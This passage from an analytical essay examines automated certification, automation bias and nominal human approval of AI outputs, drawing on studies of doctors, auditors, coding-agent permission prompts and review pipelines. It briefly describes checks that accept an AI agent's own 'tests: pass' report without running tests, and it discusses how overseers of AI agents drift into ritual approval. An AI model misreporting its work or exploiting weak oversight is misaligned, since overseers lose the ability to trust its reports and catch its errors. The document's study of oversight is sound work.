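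A human clerk would add very little here, because the authority claims nothing that its software hasn't tested. Clerks would also struggle to keep up with renewals. Since March 2026 these certificates have been valid for at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029, so each site will need about eight a year.

When something goes wrong, the certificate authority has to answer for it. In February 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in the code that rechecks whether a domain's owner has restricted which authorities may issue certificates for it. If a request covered ten domains that needed rechecking, the software checked one of them ten times. The bug affected about 3 million certificates. Let's Encrypt disclosed it, revoked 1.7 million certificates within days, and left more than a million in place because revoking them would have broken working websites.

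A visitor who loses money because of a bad certificate will probably get nothing, since certificate authorities' terms exclude most liability. Browser makers have the real power over authorities. They require audits and public incident reports, and they can stop trusting an authority, which more or less ends its business. The Dutch authority DigiNotar went bankrupt in 2011 after hackers used it to issue false certificates and browsers stopped trusting it. Entrust had not been hacked, but in 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting its new certificates because it had repeatedly failed to follow the rules.

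### Records that a step took place

Software companies use machine attestations to show how they made a program. Researchers at New York University helped develop one system for this, called in-toto. A project's owner writes a plan that lists the steps, such as testing and packaging, and the key that may sign for each. Every step produces a signed record with fingerprints of the files that went in and came out. The customer's computer then checks that the right keys signed and that the output of each step matches the input of the next. If somebody swapped a file between testing and packaging, the fingerprints would differ.

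SLSA, a framework that began at Google, grades how hard such records are to forge. Its first level for software builds requires that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign the record. The third requires the service to isolate its signing key from the developer's build steps, so that the developer can't use the key to sign a false record.

None of these records means that anyone judged the program to be good. A program with a serious security hole can have completely accurate records of every step. The top level of SLSA's newer scheme for source code requires two trusted people to review each change, but even then the record can establish only that two people approved it.

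Such records can still be more useful than a vague human statement. Suppose the footbridge firm's pipeline had issued a record showing a load of 3 kilonewtons per square metre, a moment of 250, a beam capacity of 300 and a pass. All of that would have been true. An official at the building authority who knew that the load for a crowd should be 5 could have found the mistake in seconds, but could not have found it from the engineer's seal.

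The kernel's policy requires something similar of AI assistants when they look for bugs. An assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial and report explicitly if it couldn't build or test its fix. It must never send anything itself, so a person decides whether to vouch for what it did.

### Contracts made by software

American law already allows software to bind people to contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 states have adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. Since software can commit a company to a large purchase, it may seem odd that it can't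 sign a certificate.

But a certificate reports a fact, whereas a contract makes a promise. A company that lets software order steel takes on the obligation to pay, even if no person was involved when the order was placed. No law about electronic agents can do the same for the statement "I have read this file", because it is true only if the person read the file.

The comparison does support machine attestations, because an organisation can agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever its software reports, just as it agrees to pay for whatever its software buys.

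### Seals for research papers and exam questions

Two proposals from 2026 would extend automated checking to work that people normally judge. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers publish a package that AI agents can run, with the paper as one view of its contents. The package links every claim to an experiment and to the raw results. Software would check the package's structure and rerun experiments within a budget, while human reviewers would concentrate on significance, novelty and taste. The agent rerunning an experiment can work without access to the original results, so that it can't copy the expected numbers.

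This is a sensible division of labour, and "an agent reran the main experiment and obtained the same figure" would be a useful seal on a paper. A missing seal would mean much less, because a failed rerun could easily be due to an error by the agent. In tests by Liu and colleagues, agents' success rate at reproducing results was 64.4 per cent even with the new format, which raised it from 57.4 per cent.

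*Explainability and Certification of AI-Generated Educational Assessments* (Yaacoub, Assaghir and Kar, 2026) proposes a traffic-light scheme for exam questions written by AI. The model explains which level of thinking each question is meant to test, such as recalling a fact or applying a method, and a separate classifier checks the level. The scheme then certifies the question automatically, sends it for human review or rejects it. It also records the model version, the predictions and any reviewer's actions. The paper reports that the scheme reduced instructors' workload in a trial on 500 computer science questions.

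The records would help anyone who later investigates a bad question. Certifying questions automatically is harder to defend, because a college or an accreditor could take "certified" to mean that a question is correct, fair and at the right level. Agreement between a model and a classifier supports only the claim about level, and only weakly, because both may rely on the same words. For example, a question that begins "Analyse" may require only a definition. Yaacoub and colleagues themselves warn that a model's explanations can be fluent and partly wrong. An honest label would be "A classifier also placed this question at the 'analyse' level", though a college might find it less attractive.

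### A rule for automated certification

These examples suggest that a pipeline should be allowed to issue a certification if the claim covers only what the machine checked, a named organisation takes responsibility for it, and outsiders can audit it.

| What the pipeline does | Only what the machine checked? | Named organisation behind it? | Can outsiders audit it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
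| Drafts the wording | No claim until someone signs | Not yet needed | Not yet needed | Acceptable, if the signer supplies the facts |
| Pre-fills "I have reviewed this" | No | Usually only the signer | Rarely | Not acceptable |
| Applies a person's signature | No | The name belongs to an individual | Rarely | Not acceptable |
| Issues a machine attestation | Yes, if carefully worded | Yes, if an organisation accepts responsibility | Yes, if it publishes logs or evidence | Acceptable if all three hold |

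Web certificates meet all three conditions. The Assisted-by tag made a narrow enough claim, but it fails the third condition because nobody outside could find out whether an untagged patch should have had the tag. Stephan's affidavits would have failed the first condition if software had produced them.

An organisation can often replace an unacceptable certification with an acceptable one. The pipeline could record that the surveyor had the file open for six minutes and changed one figure, instead of generating "I have reviewed this valuation". Her employer could issue that record in its own name. EU law provides for this with the electronic seal, which a company or public body uses to show that it issued a document and that nobody has altered it. Only a human being can create an electronic signature under EU law. A seal wouldn't satisfy a law that requires a particular person's signature,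 such as FDA's part 11 or the EU's rules on releasing medicines.

One serious weakness of the rule is that a company can satisfy the first condition with a claim too narrow to be useful. Suppose 5 documents in 100 contain a serious error, and a pipeline certifies every document that its check doesn't flag. The check never flags a good document. If it catches 80 per cent of the errors, 1 of the 96 certified documents is bad. If it catches 20 per cent, 4 of 99 are. Both sets of certificates can truthfully carry the words "automated check found no errors", though documents in the second set are about four times as likely to contain a serious error. The certificate should also state what share of serious errors the check catches, and an outsider should be able to verify that figure.

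Readers may also ignore the limits of a claim, however carefully the company words it. For years browsers marked secure connections with a padlock. Google reported that only 11 per cent of participants in a 2021 study understood what it meant, and Chrome replaced the icon in 2023, partly because people took it to mean that a site was trustworthy. A true statement that most people misread can do as much harm as a false one, and the rule doesn't prevent this.

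A vendor can easily meet the other two conditions in form only. It can put its name on an attestation while excluding all liability in its terms, or publish logs that nobody reads. Public logs work for web certificates because a few browser makers care about the results and can put an authority out of business. Nobody has that power over a company that sells certified exam questions. Without such oversight, the organisation behind a certificate risks little more than its reputation.

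The rule may also favour human checks too much, though it doesn't stop a company from using software that does better. If software catches 99 per cent of errors and a tired clerk catches 60, insisting on the clerk's signature seems to protect the worse check. But the company can publish the 99 per cent figure, let outsiders test it, and promise to pay for the errors that get through. Nobody would have to claim to have read anything, and this would be worth more to a customer than the signature of a clerk who glanced at the screen.

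## Does being accountable make people check AI outputs better?

Many rules on human oversight rest on the hope that people will check AI outputs more carefully if they expect to answer for the decision. Experiments support this only partly. Accountability has reduced errors when people expected to explain how accurate they had been, but it has worked less reliably when they were only told they were responsible. How much accountability could help depends on how often people miss an AI's mistakes without it.

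### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali et al., 2025) reports a registered trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and all had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Half the doctors saw unaltered recommendations, while the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Doctors given unaltered recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the other group.

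After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 18.3 percentage points over all six cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the three with flawed advice was about 37 points. Some of the gap may not be automation bias, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases, and a doctor without AI might also have missed some of these diagnoses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

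Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured resistance to wrong advice more directly. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

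In 48 of the decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their right answer in 31 of these (64.6 per cent). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the cited sources supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did. These judgements were not assigned at random, and physicians who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have been quicker to see support for it, which could explain part of the difference. Checking an AI's sources is standard advice, but in the other 17 decisions the physicians changed a right answer to a wrong one after looking at the sources.

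Experience helps, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they rated correctly:

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
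|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Studies of other professions offer less direct evidence. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students do legal tasks with and without AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview model handed in more invented material than students without AI, while those who used a tool that looks up legal sources handed in about as much as students without AI. Perry and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

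Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) got a different result when they showed 1,345 Dutch civil servants the same advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find that the civil servants deferred more to the algorithm. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice. But the civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, and may have been unusually wary.

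Telling people to be more suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because they may also reject good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode the AI in 30.5 per cent of trials, and the AI's advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. Richer interfaces changed how often participants followed the AI but not how well they could tell when it was wrong.

### What later work changed

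*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, especially in decision tasks. To beat the AI, a person has to know when to overrule it, and most participants didn't know that well enough.

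Those experiments mostly predate today's language models, but newer trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial by Everett and colleagues (2026), in which doctors worked with an AI that gave its opinion either before or after theirs. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources, but neither did clearly better than the AI alone. It is fairly well established that a good AI system with a human check does better than an unaided human, but not that it does better than the AI alone.

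In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight lends legitimacy to faulty systems. He wanted agencies to show evidence that a particular form of oversight works before they rely on it.

The general claim that "people can't do the job" now looks too strong, since the physicians in Chanda's study resisted wrong advice about two times in three. But that figure ranged from 35 to 92 per cent depending on what they thought of the citations. This variation is a good argument for Green's remedy, because an agency can't assume that a check that worked with one interface will work with another.

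### What people have to answer for

The classic experiments on accountability and automation come from aviation research. In the basic task, described in Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, eighty students flew simulated flights on a computer, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right.

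Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission). Even so, they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 compared with 83.68 for the unaided students.

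Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used this kind of task to test whether accountability would reduce both types of error. Some students were accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions, some for their response times, some for how well they tracked the target, and some for nothing. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, but accountability for speed or tracking did not.

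This makes sense because a student who has to justify her response times has a strong reason to follow the aid. Employers may create the same incentive. For example, an insurer may call a claims handler accountable for her decisions while her manager asks only how many files she closed that week. In practice she is accountable for speed, and the experiment gives no reason to expect her to catch more errors.

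In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots and found that accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only by going back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Having to explain a simulated flight to an experimenter probably adds little for pilots because they already answer to an airline and a regulator, whereas any accountability is a large change for students in a laboratory, who normally answer to nobody.

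A later experiment is more encouraging. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable.

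*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) is the closest test in a modern office setting. In the study, 93 people, mostly psychology students, played personnel managers. For each of two jobs, they had ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it hadn't recognised an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the applicants' detailed profiles.

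One group got basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors, and was told to check all relevant information before deciding. A third group read that data-protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

The second group checked more than the first, as measured by clicks, pages and time. The third group did not check more than the first, even though its members reported feeling more responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 in the basic group). With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect. People who checked more tended to choose better applicants, but this correlation doesn't prove that a warning leads to better hires.

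Even so, the third group's instructions closely resemble the wording of many companies' AI policies, and they made people feel responsible without making them check better. The warning gave people something specific to do. A company with room for only one sentence on the screen should probably write "this tool sometimes misses foreign degrees" instead of "you are responsible for this decision".

Older research on accountability helps explain the mixed results. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed it in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it, and those who have already decided tend to defend their decision.

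If a bank employee knows that the director she answers to championed the new credit model, accepting the model's score will seem easy to justify and rejecting it will seem risky. She would have better reason to check the score closely if she expected questions from an auditor who sometimes finds that the model was wrong.

### Does a signature help?

None of these experiments tested the effect of signing. The best evidence on that comes from auditing, where several countries began requiring individual partners to sign audit reports or be named publicly.

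For financial years beginning on or after 6 April 2008, Britain has required the partner who leads a company's audit to sign the report in their own name as well as the firm's. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared audits before and after the change. Afterwards, companies' accounts showed fewer signs that managers had adjusted their profits, and auditors more often issued qualified reports, which object to something in the accounts. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that partners either did more work or charged more for the risk. However, the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two.

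Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Blay and colleagues (2014) studied a similar requirement in the Netherlands and found no evidence that audit quality improved. American audit firms have had to name the lead partner since 2017, but only in a separate form filed with the regulator, and the partner doesn't have to sign personally. Cunningham and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared the affected audits with several control groups and found no consistent improvement in quality.

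The American partners were in much the same position as the airline pilots. Their firms and the regulator already knew who they were and could inspect their work, so the new form mainly gave investors their names. Doxey and colleagues (2021) found little sign that investors used the names. In Bovens's terms, the rule identified the partners to a forum that had few questions to ask them.

This suggests that a signature on AI-assisted work will help most where nobody could previously tell who made the decision. Another signature from a manager whom everyone already holds accountable is unlikely to achieve much.

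*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), a once-famous paper, claimed that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign before entering the information. In one experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top of the form reported driving about 10 per cent more miles than those who signed at the bottom, even though higher mileage could raise their premiums.

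In 2020 the same five authors and two colleagues published *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. It reported no effect in five new experiments or in a 1,235-participant repeat of one of the original laboratory studies. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month.

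No good evidence now supports moving the signature line on an approval form. The retraction doesn't show that signing is useless, since the dispute was mainly about where to sign. Even if the result had been true, it would have had limited relevance to checking AI outputs, because an honest approver can still overlook a wrong dose.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two related designs, one that made people wait for the recommendation and one that showed it only on request. The 199 participants suggested ingredient swaps to make meals healthier. Together, the three designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than just explaining the AI's recommendations did. But participants liked the most effective designs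 least, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

People who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be misled by it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, every physician committed to an answer first, but they still abandoned a correct one in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 per cent and those who gave their own first scored 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI was usually right in that trial, so there was little opportunity to test whether deciding first protects doctors from bad advice.

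The method also takes extra time, which can cancel its benefit under an objection window. The insurance employee caught 3.6 errors on average by reading 300 letters. If working out what each letter should say before she opens the AI's draft doubles her time per letter, she reads only 150 letters, which contain 3 errors on average. Even if she catches all of them, she catches fewer than before. The method is worth the extra time only if software can direct her to the risky letters or a gate holds the ones she hasn't read.

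A person's first answer can also bias the AI's. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) raises the concern that a diagnosis a doctor types into the chat can reappear in the model's output as though the model had reached it independently. A doctor who wants an independent second opinion should write down her diagnosis where the model can't see it.

Warnings about particular outputs take less effort. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one kind in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's overall accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors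 scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

That result may overstate how well the traffic light works. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Real mistakes often come from gaps or misconceptions that several models share, and in those cases the light could be green for a wrong diagnosis.

Too many warnings can also be counterproductive. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), arguments against the AI's answer reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23 per cent when shown only to users whose trust was high. Showing the arguments every time helped less and, in one setting, was worse for people with high trust than no intervention.

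### From the laboratory to a full working day

Most of these experiments contain far more AI errors than a decent system would make in practice. Half of the recommendations in the flawed arm of the 2025 Pakistani trial were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial with pathologists in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3 per cent). Only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

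Trials with planted errors therefore exaggerate how much damage automation bias does per thousand cases. But they may underestimate the share of errors that people miss, because rare targets are harder to find and errors become rarer as AI systems improve. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools in on-screen images of objects. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

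Experiments are also short. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers and later had trouble noticing even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so it is unclear how large the effect is or how quickly it develops. If he is right, a 75-minute study will tend to overestimate how well someone checks outputs after using the same tool for a year.

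Some evidence from real work suggests otherwise. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working clinics, researchers trained a classifier to distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments from notes by doctors who hadn't. The classifier did little better than guessing, so the doctors evidently weren't copying the assessments wholesale. But this result doesn't show how many errors the assessments contained or whether the doctors noticed them.

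Time pressure is probably the biggest difference. The Pakistani doctors had 12.5 minutes for each case, while Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC had about one minute for each affidavit. Signing sworn statements made Stephan about as accountable as anyone can be. Accountability can give someone a reason to check, but Stephan could hardly have checked each affidavit in a minute.

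## How can a nominal approval be recognised?

A nominal approval has the proper form but comes from someone who did not, or could not, judge what they approved. It is hard to spot from the signature alone. Jeffrey Stephan's affidavits, for example, looked just like those of someone who had read the files. An investigator also has to look at how long the approver spent, how often they disagreed with the software, what reasons they wrote down, and whether they notice planted errors.

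### When outputs arrive faster than anyone can check them

An organisation can produce nominal approvals without anyone breaking a rule. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this happens at companies where AI agents write code, automated checks test it and a developer approves each change.

They distinguish authority from capacity. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation gives them the formal right to make it, whatever they understand about it. They have capacity if, in the time available, they can work out what went into the decision, what happened to it along the way and how it could fail, well enough to take responsibility for it. Capacity depends on time, attention and access to the original material, so even an expert can lack it on a busy day. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision D has taken effect and no person or body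 E had both:

ResponsibilityVacuum(D) ⇔ Occurred(D) ∧ ∀E: ¬(Authority(E, D) ∧ Capacity(E, D))

Romanchuk and Bondar explain the vacuum with two rates. G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number that a person can meaningfully check in that time. Suppose each case file has 3,000 words. At 250 words a minute, an approver needs 12 minutes to read one, so H is 40 cases in an eight-hour day. If the pipeline sends her 400 cases a day, G is ten times H, and she has 72 seconds for each case, enough to read 300 of the 3,000 words.

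She still has to click "approve" 400 times, so she looks for something quicker to read than the file, such as a green tick from an automated check. Romanchuk and Bondar call the result "ritual review", in which the approver's action no longer depends on her understanding. They argue that once the ratio of G to H passes a threshold, τ, checking doesn't just get worse but stops influencing the decision. They don't estimate τ, which would vary with the difficulty of the cases, the approver's skill and her tools.

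When something goes wrong, the approver points to the automated checks, which may rely on the AI agent's own account of its work. Romanchuk and Bondar give a schematic example of a check that searches the agent's report for the words "tests: pass" without running any tests.

### Does the argument hold?

The paper contains no data, and it states that the vacuum follows from its assumptions and needs no empirical validation. It lists five conditions:

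- the number of decisions can exceed any fixed human capacity
- each approval requires a formal human action
- nobody is responsible for whole batches
- the organisation favours speed over depth
- authority attaches to individual decisions, not to batches or the system

The first is plausible for software, since a company can run more agents far more easily than it can hire developers. The others hold only in some workplaces. A company that lets software approve low-risk changes doesn't meet the second, and a bank where a senior manager answers for an entire function arguably doesn't meet the third. So even if the logic is sound, whether a particular office has a responsibility vacuum is an empirical question.

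The threshold is the least convincing part. An approver with 400 cases could read 40 properly and approve the other 360 unread, so that she has judged only 40. Or she could look at all 400 for 72 seconds each. If 20 cases are wrong and she catches 60 per cent of the errors in files she reads fully, the first method catches 1.2 errors on average. The second catches more if a 72-second look reveals more than 6 per cent of errors. Neither method is good, but there is no sign of a sudden collapse in these figures.

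*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that even a little checking can catch some errors. An AI reviewer checked drafts that contained either no error or one wrong figure. When it could look up a single line of the company's accounts, it caught about a third of the errors, and with nine lookups it caught them all. These results don't apply directly to people, but similar measurements on human approvers could show whether their checking must reach a threshold before it helps.

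The definition of capacity also needs work. The project lead at the footbridge firm relied on a checker and could not have reconstructed the beam calculation, even with only one report to release that week. If a colleague's sound check can give the lead capacity, a sound automated check should sometimes do so too. Romanchuk and Bondar rule out approvals based on a green tick alone, but they don't explain when someone else's check is enough.

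### Can more automated checks make approval worse?

Companies often respond to a failure by adding automated checks. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this moves them closer to a responsibility vacuum. The approver has more check results to read but no more time, so she spends less time on the code. Eventually she gets out of the habit of opening the code, and her capacity to review it falls too.

This could well happen, but it doesn't mean more errors get through. Suppose a batch contains 100 errors. If the automated checks catch a share *a* of them and the approver catches a share *h* of the rest, then 100(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*) get through.

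| | Checks catch | Approver catches of the rest | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50% | 40% | 30 |
| After adding strong checks | 80% | 10% | 18 |
| After adding weak checks | 60% | 10% | 36 |

In both lower rows the approval has become more nominal, but with strong checks the company releases fewer errors than before. Romanchuk and Bondar's claim is about who understands the decision, and they say explicitly that it isn't about the quality of the checks, so a company that cares about both understanding and quality has to measure each.

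The effect may also depend on how people use the automated results. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system in which AI flags suspicious payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, for human reviewers. When the AI detected 60 to 100 per cent of the detectable errors, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the study's target using AI-flagged review alone, and 25 to 27 did when staff also carried out ordinary reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases. A green tick, unlike a flag, gives a reviewer a reason not to open the file. But the simulation can't refute Romanchuk and Bondar's argument that people stop looking, because it assumes that reviewers correct a fixed share of the errors flagged to them.

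### What coding platforms record

If approval has become a ritual, one might expect the records to show it. Farrag and Saber looked for such records in 121 archived items, 107 of them distinct documents. These covered four coding agents (GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), GitHub's controls on code changes, and the terms and policies of seven providers. For nine events, from assigning a task to deploying the code, they noted who may act, who must check, who bears the consequences and what record remains. A second person independently classified the main checking mechanisms and agreed with 23 of 25 decisions.

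Their grid separates whether a check is compulsory from whether a person performs it:

| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Approval by another developer, if the team has switched on this requirement | Cursor's automatic approval of changes below a risk threshold |
| Optional | Advice in the documentation to review changes before merging them | Cursor's Bugbot, which looks for bugs in every change but blocks nothing |

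Even the mechanisms in the top left cell guarantee very little. By default, GitHub won't run automated workflows on an agent's change until someone with the right permissions clicks a button, but that person can click without reading the change. Users can switch off, or may be able to bypass, 13 of the 15 compulsory mechanisms that Farrag and Saber list.

The top right cell is the most unusual because Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating its suggestions, yet this product does the evaluating itself and records the result as an approval. Farrag and Saber see no contradiction, since a user can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it, but they object that nobody can tell from the approval whether a person or the software made the judgement. On 1 September 2026 GitHub announced a similar option, off by default, for its own review tool.

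None of the documents describes a record showing that a user carried out the duty to check. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not what they looked at or whether they approved the change or only commented on it. It keeps these entries for 180 days, so they may be gone by the time someone investigates who endorsed a change and why.

The study covers documentation, not what developers do. Its claims that something is missing need some caution, because Farrag and Saber formally tested eight of them and other readers refuted five. But the finding about the duty to check held up when Farrag and Saber had the relevant pages reread.

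### Time per case

Time per case is the easiest sign to measure, because a manager only has to divide hours by cases. It is strong evidence of nominal approval when the time is too short for the work to be possible, such as 72 seconds to read 3,000 words. This is why it matters in lawsuits over how fast insurers deny claims. A long time proves little about whether the approver reviewed the case properly, because they may have left the file open while doing something else.

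Average review times can also mislead. An average of 72 seconds over 40 cases could mean that the approver spent 72 seconds on each case, or that she spent 20 seconds on each of 36 obvious cases and 9 minutes on each of the 4 hard ones. The second pattern may be excellent work. To tell the two patterns apart, a manager has to look at the times for the hard cases separately.

If review times fall after a company introduces a better tool for checking AI work, the approvers may still be working as well as before. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it, and their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. They also felt more confident, so approvers' confidence in such a tool doesn't prove that they are reviewing well.

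### Override rates

The override rate is the share of outputs that a person changes or rejects. In several real systems it is very low.

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could apply for. Clerks could change the result, but according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The report attributes this mostly to lack of time, but also to clerks' fear of trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned the decision. In the government's own evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, so the low rate of changes does not show that clerks agreed with the software. The government later decided to abolish the profiling.

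The official rate probably misses some disagreement as well. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. For example, clerks had to match each answer about obstacles to finding work to one of 22 options, and they could change the score by choosing a different option, without recording an override.

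Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers can raise the risk level. In a New York Times investigation, reprinted as The Star's *an algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), officials said that officers accept the system's score about 95 per cent of the time. An outside audit, Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure, though The Markup's *police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. About 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk, and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk, have reported further harm. Some of those scores were clearly too low in hindsight, but the figures don't show how many an attentive officer could have corrected at the time.

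Coding agents ask for permission before they run certain commands or change files. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of these requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so most of the approvals may be right. The figure leaves out users who got tired of the requests and switched them off.

A low override rate proves little by itself because a very accurate system also produces one. Suppose three offices each process 10,000 outputs:

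| | Accurate system, careful approver | Poor system, careless approver | Poor system, approver who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Good outputs rejected | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong outputs released | 10 | 900 | 990 |

If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the approver rejects and f the share of good outputs that she rejects, the override rate is ec + (1 − e)f. The rate alone is therefore not enough to work out e, c or f. Setting a target for the rate doesn't ensure real review either, because approvers can meet a 5 per cent target by rejecting every twentieth case, whether or not it is wrong.

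An independent check of approved outputs would quickly distinguish between the offices. In 100 randomly chosen approvals from each, an auditor would expect to find probably no errors in the first office, about 9 in the second and 10 in the third. Changes in the override rate can also help. When an update tripled the errors in the insurer's letters, the attentive employee stopped three times as many. If her override rate had stayed the same, the insurer would have had good reason to ask whether she was checking the letters properly.

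### Written reasons

An approver's notes can help show that she reviewed the work, including under the legal tests of meaningful involvement. They are most useful when they contain something she could have learned only by checking the documents. "Load of 5 in the report matches page 3 of the brief" is much better evidence than "reviewed and found satisfactory". If the same sentence appears in 200 files, it is probably a template, like the standard paragraph that Fujitsu's employees used in their witness statements. But even a specific note is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a language model can write one from the file in seconds.

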